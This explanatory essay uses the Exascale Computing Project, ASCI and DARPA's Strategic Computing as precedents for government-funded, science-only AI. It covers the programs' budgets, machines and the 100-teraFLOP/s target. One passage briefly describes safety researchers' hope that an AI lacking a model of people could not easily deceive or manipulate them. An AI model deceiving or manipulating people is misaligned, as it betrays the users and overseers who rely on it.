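# The Exascale Computing Project and earlier US supercomputing programs as precedents for state-built AI

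## The programs and the question they are asked to answer

The US Department of Energy (DOE) ran the Exascale Computing Project (ECP) from 2016 to 2024 to prepare scientific software, and some of the technology underneath it, for computers able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Since the Second World War, the US government has repeatedly paid for computers faster than any commercial buyer wanted, at first to design nuclear weapons, then to judge their condition without exploding any, and later for science at large. ECP's closest predecessor, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), began in 1995, three years after the United States stopped testing its nuclear weapons. The two programs also bear on the newer question of whether a government could pay for a kind of AI that companies have little reason to build.

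### Why simulating physics takes so much arithmetic

A supercomputer is a very large number of processors connected by a fast network and working on one problem at once. El Capitan, the fastest in the United States, has about 11.3 million processor cores and draws nearly 30 megawatts, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers each June and November. The usual measure of speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 of these operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. An exascale machine reaches at least one exaFLOP/s.

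A computer's measured speed depends a good deal on the test. The TOP500 ranking uses High-Performance Linpack, which times a machine as it solves an enormous set of linear equations in double precision, using 64-bit numbers with about 16 significant decimal digits. Most physical simulation needs that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, but most AI training can use shorter numbers, which make arithmetic faster. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024) reports that Aurora reached 1.012 exaFLOP/s on Linpack and 10.6 exaFLOP/s on a test that allows lower precision.

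Linpack is also an easy test, because it keeps the processors busy with arithmetic and seldom leaves them waiting for data. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, is harder because the machine must keep fetching numbers from memory, as it must for many physics codes. El Capitan scores 1.809 exaFLOP/s on Linpack and 17.41 petaFLOP/s on the harder test, about one percent as much.

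The demand for this speed comes from the way computers simulate physics. A program divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as density, velocity and temperature. It uses the state of each cell and its neighbors to calculate how those numbers change over a very short interval, updates them all, and starts again. The method is older than the electronic computer. *From Mars to Minerva*, Seidel's history of computing in the nuclear laboratories, describes how wartime staff at Los Alamos did it with office machines. One deck of punched cards held the state of an imploding bomb at one instant, and the staff passed the deck through a dozen IBM machines to get the state at the next. Repeating this for every step of a single problem took three months.

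Finer detail makes a simulation require much more arithmetic. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many of them. The time step usually has to halve as well, since a pressure wave should not cross several cells in one step, so the work grows sixteenfold. By the same rule, ten times finer resolution requires ten thousand times the arithmetic, and a computer a thousand times faster makes the resolution less than six times finer.

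The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the weapons program's computing needs in *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). The study describes a simulation, run around 2000, of a shock wave passing through about one cubic millimeter of solid explosive. The simulation used roughly a billion cells on ASCI Red, then one of the fastest computers in existence, but the machine had too little memory to include friction or the way the crystals deform. The laboratories told the study committee that a predictive three-dimensional model of the explosive in a weapon would need billions to trillions of cells. Simulating neutrons is harder because a program has to track their directions and energies at every point in space, which turns a three-dimensional problem into a six-dimensional one, plus time.

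A simulation that has a trillion cells, does a thousand operations on each cell at every step, and runs for a million steps needs 10^21 operations. A one-teraFLOP/s computer, the best available in 1996, would take about 32 years to run it. El Capitan would take nine minutes at its Linpack speed and about 16 hours at the speed it reaches on the harder benchmark.

This demand for computing has no obvious limit. The National Academies committee concluded that how much computing is enough depends on what the simulation is for. Comparing rough models with experiments is routine today, but even an exascale machine cannot predict from basic physics how a solid explosive detonates.

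### Who owns the machines

DOE's computing work grew out of the atomic bomb project. *ASCR@40* (Hendrickson, Messina and colleagues, 2020), a history that a DOE advisory committee commissioned, traces this work to the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime laboratories. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, pressed the commission to fund research in digital computing. The government split the commission in two in 1975, and the half that did research became part of the new DOE in 1977.

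Two branches of the department now run supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has been responsible for nuclear weapons since 2000, and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and assess them. The Office of Science pays for open research, and its largest machines are at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois. The government owns the laboratories, but contractors manage them, an arrangement that also dates from the war.

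### From ENIAC to exascale

The US Army financed ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, but the war ended before it could do so. Its first job, on December 10, 1945, was a problem from Los Alamos. *December 1945*, an article from the American Physical Society, describes the program as still classified and probably about igniting a hydrogen bomb. A co-author of a book on ENIAC was more definite on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of computing historians, writing that the calculation checked whether the physicist Edward Teller's basic approach to such a bomb could work. According to Summerscales (2023) in *Hitting the Jackpot*, ENIAC was more than a thousand times faster than its nearest electromechanical competitor.

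For the next 47 years the laboratories could check their calculations by setting off a bomb, so fairly simple programs were good enough. That ended in 1992, when the United States began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear explosive tests. President Clinton signed a treaty banning such tests in 1996, but it has yet to take effect, so the moratorium still rests on policy. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether that meant explosions or only missile trials. The following September, Hall (2026) counted the moratorium as unbroken in *30 years later*.

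ASCI was the computing half of the response. It set out to reach 100 teraFLOP/s within ten years, enough for a first attempt at simulating weapons in three dimensions. According to the program's own history, *25 Years of Accomplishments*, ASCI Red became the first teraFLOP/s machine in 1996, ASCI Purple met the 100-teraFLOP/s goal in 2005, and Roadrunner passed one petaFLOP/s in 2008. By then ASCI had become a permanent program under the name Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC).

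The next push, the National Strategic Computing Initiative, covered the whole government. President Obama created it by executive order in July 2015, with DOE, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation as lead agencies. Its first objective was to speed up the delivery of an exascale system. ECP followed in 2016, with money from the Office of Science and NNSA. Hendrickson and colleagues call it the largest computing project in US history. The Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* describes a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort that funded 2,800 people. ECP's job was to have programs ready that could use the exascale computers when they arrived. DOE bought the computers under separate contracts, which the $1.8 billion does not include.

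DOE has three such computers.

| Machine | Laboratory | Branch of DOE | First exascale result | Linpack speed, November 2026 (exaFLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) | World rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 3 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Office of Science | 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 4 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 2 |

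Frontier was the first computer on the TOP500 list to pass one exaFLOP/s, and it led the list until El Capitan overtook it in 2024. Frontier and Aurora serve open science, while El Capitan does classified work on the nuclear stockpile. All three slipped a place in June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first appeared on the list at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts LineShine first in November, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. The ranking covers only computers whose owners choose to submit a result, and most of the companies that train large AI models do not.

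### The question

Some AI safety researchers propose building domain-restricted AI, which would know only science and engineering. Such a system might learn from physics, chemistry, mathematics and experimental data, while its makers left out, as far as they could, anything that would teach it about people or about itself. The researchers hope that an AI with no model of people would be poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate them. By contrast, the best-known products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are general-purpose models, trained on a vast range of human writing and usable for almost any task.

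Companies have reason to prefer general-purpose models because most of what customers pay for involves people, such as answering questions in ordinary language, drafting letters, dealing with the customers' own clients and interpreting vague requests. A developer that removed material about people from its training data would lose most of that business. There is some private demand for narrow scientific models, for instance in drug discovery, but a domain-restricted system on the scale of the leading commercial models may need public funding.

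In the supercomputing programs, the state paid for advanced computing that commercial buyers had not asked for, and the budgets and results are on record. The mismatch between what the market demands and what the government needs persists. The National Academies found in 2023 that chip makers were concentrating on AI, embedded systems and cloud services, and that it was quite uncertain whether the resulting lower-precision processors would suit NNSA's work.

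ASCI and ECP, though, built computers and simulation codes, not AI, at least in the sense at issue. ECP supported some machine learning, and all three exascale machines can train AI models, but the programs were mainly for simulation. Scientists write most of the physics in a simulation code themselves and can compare each part with measurements, whereas an AI model picks up its behavior in training, and its makers find out afterwards what it can do. So the comparison can't be assumed and has to be argued, and parts of it will hold better than others.

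The ways of paying for hardware probably carry over most easily, since the same processors can serve supercomputing or AI. Setting a goal for AI looks harder. A weapons laboratory could estimate how many cells a calculation needed and use that to work out the speed and memory required. Nobody has an equivalent way to calculate how much a domain-restricted AI should know, or how little it may know about people.

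ASCI also had no commercial rival for its main task, because no company sold a product that could reliably assess whether a nuclear warhead would work. A domain-restricted AI would face several rivals from the start, since general-purpose models already do a great deal of science and engineering, and their makers are improving them with private money.

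## Why commercial buyers did not pay for the fastest computers

Designing a new supercomputer costs roughly the same whether the maker sells five or five thousand. Engineers have to develop the processors, memory and network, and programmers have to write an operating system and compilers, before the first customer receives a machine. If nobody buys the machine, the maker can't recover the money, which economists call a sunk cost.

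The price of each machine therefore depends heavily on the number of buyers. Suppose the design costs $200 million and each machine costs another $20 million to build. A maker with ten buyers has to charge $40 million per machine to break even, while a maker with a thousand buyers can charge $20.2 million. Supercomputer makers were usually much closer to the first case. The United States had about 400 conventional supercomputers in March 1989, after six years of very fast growth, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland with Shiman, 2002), a history of military computing research. Several companies shared that market.

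Most commercial buyers could also wait, because the price of a given speed kept falling. Government users behaved differently. A committee observed in the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) that when the technology improved, federal agencies did not just buy the same performance for less money. They asked for more performance. (The council is the working arm of the National Academies.)

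A private buyer will also pay no more for a computer than it expects to earn or save with it. In the late 1980s the Aluminum Company of America used a supercomputer to study better designs for aluminum cans, but the machine belonged to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which the National Science Foundation helped to set up. Nuclear deterrence is very valuable to the country, but nobody can sell it to one household and withhold it from the next. Published climate research is similar, because one reader's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call such things public goods, and private firms tend to supply too little of them. Many of a supercomputer's most valuable results are public goods, although the machine itself is not, because an hour of its time given to one group is lost to the others.

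The National Research Council committee gave two reasons for public funding. The government was the main customer, so it needed an industry able to supply it, as it does for fighter aircraft. Supercomputing research also benefited people well beyond the agencies that paid for it. Techniques first tried in supercomputers later appeared in ordinary processors, and government grants to the supercomputer center at the University of Illinois supported Mosaic, an early web browser. Software was a particular problem because better programming tools would help every user, but no single team gained enough from writing them. The committee rejected a third argument, popular in Washington, that subsidies would make American products more competitive abroad.

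These reasons justify different amounts of spending. An agency that needs a computer for its own work can base its spending on the value of that work alone. The wider benefits could justify spending more, but it is hard to say how much more, because nobody could have predicted a benefit like the Mosaic browser when requesting the money. The committee also warned that public funding can do harm, because agencies may settle on one design too early and suppliers may put their effort into political influence instead of better machines.

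### The case for commodity parts

The main objection to all this was that the government no longer needed special supercomputers. In 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore gave a conference talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros", about the cheap microprocessors in workstations and personal computers. If a chip costs $200 million to design and the maker sells ten million of them, each one has to recover only $20 of the design cost. Millions of ordinary customers were paying for faster processors every year, and a laboratory could wire large numbers of them together. (Demand from AI companies now has the same effect on the cost of AI chips.)

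*Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* (McCoy, Clouse and Neely) describes a three-year project at Livermore, led by Brooks, that bought a 64-processor machine, later doubled its size, and paid scientists from across the laboratory to rewrite their programs for it. *The U.S. Government Role in HPC* (Neely, 2014) attributes the end of specialized American supercomputers to microprocessors.

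The cheap parts suited some problems better than others. Weather forecasters compare many slightly different simulations, each of which can run on its own modest group of processors. The National Research Council committee accepted that commodity machines gave good value for this. A climate scientist may instead need one simulation covering a very long period. The processors running it must keep exchanging data, so adding more of them helps little if the network between them is slow.

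In 1996 the organization that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research chose four Japanese NEC supercomputers on a five-year, $35 million lease. Within two months the losing American bidder, which owned Cray Research, filed a complaint that NEC was selling below fair value. The US government imposed a 454 percent duty on NEC's machines, and the center could not upgrade its computers for almost two years. Its scientists then had to rewrite the major climate models for commodity equipment. Even after years of tuning, the center's programs as a whole reached only 4.5 percent efficiency on one large IBM system.

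That figure arose partly because the programmers had originally written the models for a different kind of machine. The episode also illustrates the political risk the committee had in mind, since a policy that protected an American supplier held back American science. The commodity side was largely right about processors, but the mass market did not supply a fast enough network, enough memory close to the processor, or software for thousands of chips working on one problem. Public money was still useful for filling those gaps, which was a narrower job than paying for a whole computer from scratch.

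### The laboratories as first customer

Before microprocessors, the government often did pay for the whole computer. In the 1950s the Air Force financed SAGE, a network of computers for directing air defense, and IBM built the machines. According to Roland, IBM applied what it learned to the commercial computers that made it the dominant manufacturer.

The weapons laboratories did something similar on a smaller scale. Livermore's scientists worked with Remington Rand's engineers to design LARC, one of the first computers to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Los Alamos responded by ordering Stretch from IBM. Neely notes that Stretch reached only half its intended speed and that people at the time considered it a failure, but many of its innovations went into IBM's very successful System/360. Los Alamos had taken on part of the risk of an experiment that gave much of its benefit to IBM's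 later customers.

The laboratories then became early buyers of machines designed by Seymour Cray, the leading supercomputer designer of the period. Livermore received a CDC 6600, about three times as fast as Stretch, in 1966. Los Alamos received a Cray-1 in 1976, and Livermore got one two years later. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron 2017) describes the choice of a new supplier at Los Alamos in the mid-1960s as a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users, although the laboratory later remembered it as a smooth change.

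The sociologist Donald MacKenzie concluded in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories on the Development of Supercomputing* (1991) that the laboratories did much to define "supercomputer" as the fastest possible machine for floating-point arithmetic, but had much less influence on particular designs. Their programs gave them reason to care about arithmetic. Livermore staff told MacKenzie, in a passage quoted in the University of Aizu's *LA, LLNL, and Supercomputing*, that one time step for one cell took perhaps 200 operations in a code of the early 1960s and 20,000 in a modern one. The laboratories influenced software more directly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists several of its early innovations that affected suppliers' products, including ways for many users to share a computer and for an interrupted calculation to resume where it stopped.

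MacKenzie also found that weapons work led the laboratories to favor mainstream computers, which added parallel processing gradually, over radical designs that depended on it from the start. Another part of the government sponsored the radical designs.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, paid for new parallel computers as part of a much larger plan. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed to create "machine intelligence", meaning computers that could see, understand speech and handle situations their programmers had not foreseen. Of the earlier US programs, this one came closest to state-built AI. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and, by Roland's account, spent $1,000,417,775.68 over the life of the program.

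The plan arranged the work in layers. At the bottom were shared tools, including a service that made experimental chips for university researchers. Above them came better microelectronics, and then parallel computers. The next layer was AI software for vision, speech, ordinary language and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. At the top were three military demonstrations:

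- a vehicle for the Army that could drive itself;
- an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots;
- a planning system for naval battles.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the forerunner of the internet, wanted to fund promising research and see what it made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications to guide the research. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's willingness to name specific products with winning support for the program in Washington. Alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program with similar aims, also helped. But Cooper's approach meant that the demonstrations started at the same time as the research they were supposed to use.

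This affected the self-driving vehicle most. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-ton vehicle and tested it near Denver, and the University of Maryland supplied its first software for following a road. The software worked in the laboratory but failed outdoors. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt from other vehicles caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road. The first method sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. A second worked only on flat ground, a third handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

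DARPA had also promised regular public demonstrations. Roland reports more than 400 test runs in the two months before one of them. Martin Marietta's engineers had little time for risky new software from the universities, so they chose whatever would get them through the next demonstration. One obstacle-avoidance program was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and its developers couldn't test it in a parking lot.

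DARPA's robotic vehicle did make progress. In the summer of 1987 it drove itself across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had calculated from a digital map and its own sensors. That November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour in its formal demonstration, against a target of 10. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project, and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones on the panel's advice. It canceled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

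The pilot's assistant had more support. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each led a team and shared the costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. The teams produced some useful components, but the project ended without the complete assistant DARPA had promised.

The Navy's planning system was the clear success. Its first part kept track of which ships in the Pacific were ready for duty and helped staff reassign them. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what had taken the fleet's staff about 15 hours. The Navy helped pay for the system, the developers worked closely with the people who would use it, and the fleet came to rely on it routinely. The task was also easier for AI than driving, since a computer can handle a list of ships and their condition much more easily than a picture of a road.

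Several other parts of Strategic Computing lasted. By 1989 a speech system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to normal speaking speed. A later planning tool, DART, helped the military move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Its admirers say this alone repaid everything the program spent on AI, though Roland repeats the claim without testing it. Carnegie Mellon University kept improving its own self-driving vans. A later van used neural networks, which the program had discounted and which are the ancestors of today's AI models.

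Some participants blamed budget cuts for the program's loss of support. A 1985 law forced automatic cuts in federal spending, and President Reagan exempted missile defense, so other military research took larger cuts. In 1986 the program's funding in DARPA's main computing office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

The budget cuts don't explain the results very well. The budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million that year, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose again the next year. Yet the parallel computers made more progress. The best argument for the budget explanation is that some AI projects never received the faster machines they had expected. Even so, Carnegie Mellon's researchers still reported in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

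Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI lacked the necessary ideas and that more money would not produce them. Under him, the office's annual spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million in two years. Parallel computing did better, and its manager, Stephen Squires, focused increasingly on building a computer that could do a trillion operations a second. In 1991 DARPA split the office into separate software and hardware parts, and the original plan to join the layers of hardware and software was effectively over.

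Roland's explanation is that DARPA tried to manage research as if it were engineering. A spacecraft has millions of parts, but its builders know roughly what each one has to do and can fix the ones that lag behind. Strategic Computing depended on parts that hadn't been invented yet, so nobody could schedule when they would fit together. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, reaches a similar conclusion, that many of the goals were premature. This seems right for vision and general expert systems, but less so for speech recognition, where researchers had a narrow task and a standard way to measure progress.

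The program ended quietly on June 30, 1993. Congress never asked for a full accounting, and Roland recommends that it require one whenever it pays for a research project this large.

### The 1991 Act and the shrinking market

By then Squires's work on fast computers had become part of a wider federal effort. In 1989 the White House science office published a plan to support supercomputers, software, a national research network and training, with annual spending to rise to nearly $600 million by the fifth year. The plan listed "grand challenges" such as predicting the climate and designing drugs, instead of machine intelligence. Many of these needed a great deal of arithmetic, so faster computers could help with them whether or not AI advanced.

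President Bush's economic advisers disliked the idea because they thought the government should not favor particular industries. Roland quotes one of them, Michael Boskin, as seeing no difference between potato chips and semiconductor chips. Supporters learned to emphasize the country's need for computing more than competition with Japan. In Congress, Senator Al Gore championed the plan, and committees argued over whether the Department of Energy should lead it. They agreed to share the work among several agencies, and the High Performance Computing Act became law on December 9, 1991.

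The Act provided no money. For its first year, the administration had asked Congress for $638 million for the agencies' high-performance computing work, $149 million more than the year before. After 1992 the Clinton administration, with Gore as vice president, shifted the emphasis toward the internet, and the National Research Council committee later described the result as a broader and more diffuse program of computer science research. The program may well have been a good use of public money, but it did not give supercomputer makers a large customer with one urgent problem.

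As the Cold War ended, Congress wanted to spend less on defense, and Livermore's computing center shrank from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992. Automation accounted for some of the reduction, but spending on new machines also slowed sharply. McCoy and colleagues recall that the first head of ASCI at Livermore later showed the laboratory's managers a chart on which Livermore's computing power was slightly below Finland's.

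Computers built from microprocessors were taking over the cheaper end of the market. Supercomputer makers had fewer customers to spread their design costs over, and raising prices would have driven more of them away. Cray Computer Corporation, which Seymour Cray had founded to build even faster machines, abandoned one model after delays and cost overruns and went bankrupt before releasing the next.

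Thinking Machines had depended heavily on DARPA. The agency helped pay for the development of its parallel computers and placed at least 16 of one model with organizations, some of which paid for their own machines. By 1993 Thinking Machines and Intel had about two-thirds of the commercial market for such computers. Rivals complained, and a congressional audit found that DARPA had not taken part in any major purchase of the rivals' new machines and that the software was still too primitive to make parallel computers useful. DARPA removed Squires in August 1993, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy. Some observers think DARPA's support had sheltered the company from ordinary customers for too long.

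DARPA was funding technology it hoped others would want, while the weapons laboratories were buying tools for their own work. When IBM's Stretch computer fell short, Los Alamos still needed a faster computer to design weapons, whereas the Army could carry on without its robotic vehicle. A customer like Los Alamos will keep paying after a failure, which gives the supplier another chance. Such a customer could not have supplied the ideas that computer vision lacked in 1987, but simulation had no such gap, because physicists already knew how to use more arithmetic to get a more detailed answer.

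Even the weapons laboratories could manage with slower computers while nuclear tests continued, so their computing was fairly easy to cut as the Cold War ended. ASCI, whose aims included keeping suppliers in business, was funded only after the tests had stopped.

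## How the end of nuclear testing became a computing requirement

The testing moratorium began with an energy and water bill that President George H. W. Bush signed on October 2, 1992. Congress had set it to last nine months, but President Clinton extended it in July 1993. In August 1995 Clinton backed a "zero-yield" treaty, which the administration took to forbid any underground test that released nuclear energy, however little. He cited assurances from the Secretary of Energy and the directors of the weapons laboratories that they could maintain the deterrent without testing. They would rely on stockpile stewardship, a program of inspections, laboratory experiments and simulation.

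The plans for the simulation part were already a year old. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history of ASCI by one of its early leaders, traces them to Victor Reis, who took charge of DOE's weapons programs in August 1993. Reis had orders to shrink the weapons complex and knew that the president wanted a test ban. He told Larzelere that the first task was to save the laboratories, and that the test ban provided the reason to do so. The laboratories needed big experiments and big computing.

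ASCI had an institutional purpose as well as a technical one. That is a good reason to check the numbers behind the technical case, though it doesn't make the case wrong. The first plan, in July 1994, called for memory and processor speed to increase at least 1,000-fold by the first half of the next decade. ASCI's more demanding goal of 100 teraFLOP/s (100 trillion operations per second) came from an early calculation at Livermore. The lab's most powerful computer at the time ran at 13.7 gigaFLOP/s (13.7 billion operations per second), so the goal was about 7,300 times as fast.

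### Why old weapons needed new computers

The laboratories had designed the same weapons on computers that did between a few million and a few billion operations per second. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, gives four reasons why these computers were enough. Key parts were highly symmetrical, the designers did not need to model all the physics, tests settled any remaining doubts, and new weapons routinely replaced old ones before they wore out.

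Simulating a symmetrical part takes much less arithmetic. If the part is a perfect sphere, a program only has to model what happens along one line from the center outwards. If the part is round like a bottle, the program only has to model a flat slice from the axis to the edge. But damage from aging may not be symmetrical. In a two-dimensional model, a small pit on one side of a bottle-shaped part would become a groove running all the way around it. To study the pit itself, a program has to model the whole part in three dimensions.

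The older codes' simplified physics relied on test data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan*, the codes contained many adjustable factors, which scientists set separately for each weapon to match its test results. This worked well while a weapon stayed close to its tested condition. If a part aged, or a factory replaced it with one made differently, the adjustments might no longer hold, and there would be no new test to correct them.

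The weapons were going to change, both as they aged and as their parts were remade. The laboratories had designed them to last about 20 years and now had to keep them indefinitely. Nobody understood well how the radioactive material in the weapons would affect the other parts over long periods. Some of the original manufacturing processes no longer existed. When the production of plutonium cores moved from Rocky Flats in Colorado to Los Alamos, for example, the processes and materials changed, so the laboratory had to show that the new cores would perform like the old ones. There was often little room for error, because the designers had made the weapons as small and light as they could.

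Simulating weapons in three dimensions and with more complete physics required more arithmetic. The loss of tests and replacement weapons made accurate results more important but did not determine how many operations were needed, so someone still had to decide how much detail was enough.

### Checking the 100-teraFLOP/s figure

Some two-dimensional weapons calculations took up to 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, according to GAO. Moving to three dimensions made a calculation 1,000 times larger, as one would expect if the third dimension were about a thousand cells deep. More detailed physics could make it "another 100,000 times larger". From these estimates, GAO wrote, DOE concluded that it would need 100 teraFLOP/s to finish the calculation in a reasonable time, generally no more than several days.

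These figures don't fit together. The two factors multiply to 100 million. One Y-MP processor could do at most about 0.33 gigaFLOP/s, so a 100-teraFLOP/s computer would be about 300,000 times as fast. The calculation would take

500 hours × 100,000,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 167,000 hours, or 19 years.

Suppose instead that 100,000 was the total increase, made up of 1,000 for the third dimension and 100 for better physics. Then it would take

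500 hours × 100,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 167 hours, or about a week.

The second reading is much more plausible. Larzelere's *Delivering Insight* quotes 1996 testimony by Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, that the three-dimensional calculations would take 100 years on existing machines and that the laboratories needed computers 10,000 times more powerful. A 10,000-fold speedup would cut 100 years to a little under four days. *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), an article in Livermore's magazine Science & Technology Review, also described the goal as a factor of 100,000, but it was comparing the speeds of computers, not the sizes of calculations.

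| Where the figure comes from | Older computer in the comparison | Increase in speed | Implied speed of the older computer, if the goal is 100 teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's early estimate | Livermore's most powerful | about 7,300 | 13.7 gigaFLOP/s |
| Hecker's testimony | The largest readily available in 1996 | 10,000 | 10 gigaFLOP/s |
| GAO | Those used to design the weapons | 10,000 | 10 gigaFLOP/s |
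| Science & Technology Review | The Cray J-90 that Livermore's weapons scientists were using | 100,000 | 1 gigaFLOP/s |

Most of the disagreement comes from using different older computers for comparison. Livermore's 7,300 is consistent with the one-week answer, because a 13.7-gigaFLOP/s machine was already about 40 times as fast as one Y-MP processor. None of the comparisons comes close to 100 million. GAO probably applied the factor for the third dimension twice, although the comparisons don't prove how DOE did its calculation.

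Even the one-week estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new computer would use its processors as efficiently as the old one. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists who advise the government, reported in *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) that ASCI's codes achieved between 0.5 and 15 percent of the computers' peak speed, mainly because of slow memory. Machines built specially for science, such as the Y-MP, typically achieved about half of their peak speed on many demanding programs. If efficiency fell from 50 percent to 5 percent, the calculation would take ten weeks instead of one.

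The 100-teraFLOP/s figure was therefore a reasonable estimate of scale, probably right to within a factor of ten or so. Livermore's staff treated it as a minimum, calling it the "entry-level" capability, just enough for three-dimensional simulations that matched what scientists then understood about the physics.

### Why it had to happen by about 2005

At a workshop in Santa Fe in September 1994, Reis told laboratory scientists and computer companies that they had ten years to make the simulations good enough. Otherwise, he said, the country would have to go back to testing, which would probably not be an option.

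The 2004 date came from the aging of both the weapons and the people who understood them. By then, according to Science & Technology Review's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000), nearly all the weapons would be at least 20 years old, and most of the scientists and engineers who had worked on weapons in the testing era would have reached retirement age. The laboratories needed these people to check the new codes because they knew how to interpret the records of old tests and could compare a simulation with what they had seen real weapons do. If the codes were finished after these people had left, fewer people could judge whether to trust the results.

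The deadline greatly affected what the government had to pay for. A 7,300-fold increase in ten years required speeds to double about every nine months. At the industry's usual pace of doubling every 18 months to two years, speeds would have risen roughly 30- to 100-fold over the decade, and Livermore would have reached 100 teraFLOP/s between about 2014 and 2021. If physics had been the only concern, the laboratories could have waited, like most commercial buyers, and bought the computers for less.

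The deadline was approximate because experienced reviewers would retire one at a time. GAO gave the target as 2004, but by the 2001 program plan it had become 2005, with full operation by 2010. The planners described the whole period from 2004 to 2010 as critical. The program would have lost some of its experienced reviewers during a one-year delay and might have lost nearly all of them during a ten-year delay.

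### The directors' doubts

The laboratory directors whose assurances Clinton had cited were less confident about the computing. In part of his testimony, Hecker warned about the size of the job. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, told Congress in 1996 that existing technology was inadequate and that hardware and software together would have to improve by another factor of 100 to 1,000. He also said that some aspects of nuclear explosive design were still not understood at the level of physical principles.

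Robinson's second point was more serious, because a faster computer can solve known equations in finer detail but can't supply missing ones. Representative Floyd Spence, chairman of the House National Security Committee, quoted both directors in a report hostile to the administration's policy, subtitled *Erosion by Design*. He chose quotations that helped the case against the policy, but neither director was saying that ASCI should not go ahead. The Senate Armed Services Committee had also questioned the whole approach in 1995. An ASCI newsletter reported at the time that the committee saw only two near-term options, underground tests and hydronuclear experiments (very small tests that release hardly any nuclear energy).

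Bruce Tarter, who directed Livermore, had a more practical worry. He recalled in 2005 that he had been "very skeptical" because the approach was completely new and two early parallel machines Livermore had recently bought had not lived up to their full potential. By 2005 he thought ASCI had been great for the laboratory. Larzelere gives some credit for changing minds to the appointment of experienced weapons scientists to lead ASCI and to regular meetings where researchers could criticize the program, but says the delivery of working computers and codes finally persuaded people.

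The JASON study suggests that Robinson's doubt outlasted the others. Schwitters and colleagues wrote that nobody accurately knew plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure to its density and temperature, and that there was no clear way to find it. They also gave an example of a problem that was too big to simulate. Metals consist of tiny crystals, typically 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimeter across, and a shock wave travels differently through each one depending on the crystal's orientation. Simulating this properly in an object 10 centimeters wide would take about 10^15 cells, and even then nobody would know how the crystals in a particular piece of metal were arranged. They concluded that no foreseeable calculation could substitute for experiment.

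### One large calculation or many smaller ones

Congress had ordered the JASON study because the Senate's appropriations committee doubted that the weapons program needed all the computers it was buying. In its report, which JASON (2003) quoted in a presentation, the committee suspected "a well intentioned, but insufficiently justified, desire" for larger and faster machines.

Schwitters and colleagues distinguished two needs that the 100-teraFLOP/s goal had combined, capability and capacity. Capability is the most computing power available for a single job. Capacity is the total computing power of all available machines. A laboratory with one 100-teraFLOP/s computer has more capability than a laboratory with a hundred 1-teraFLOP/s computers, but the same capacity.

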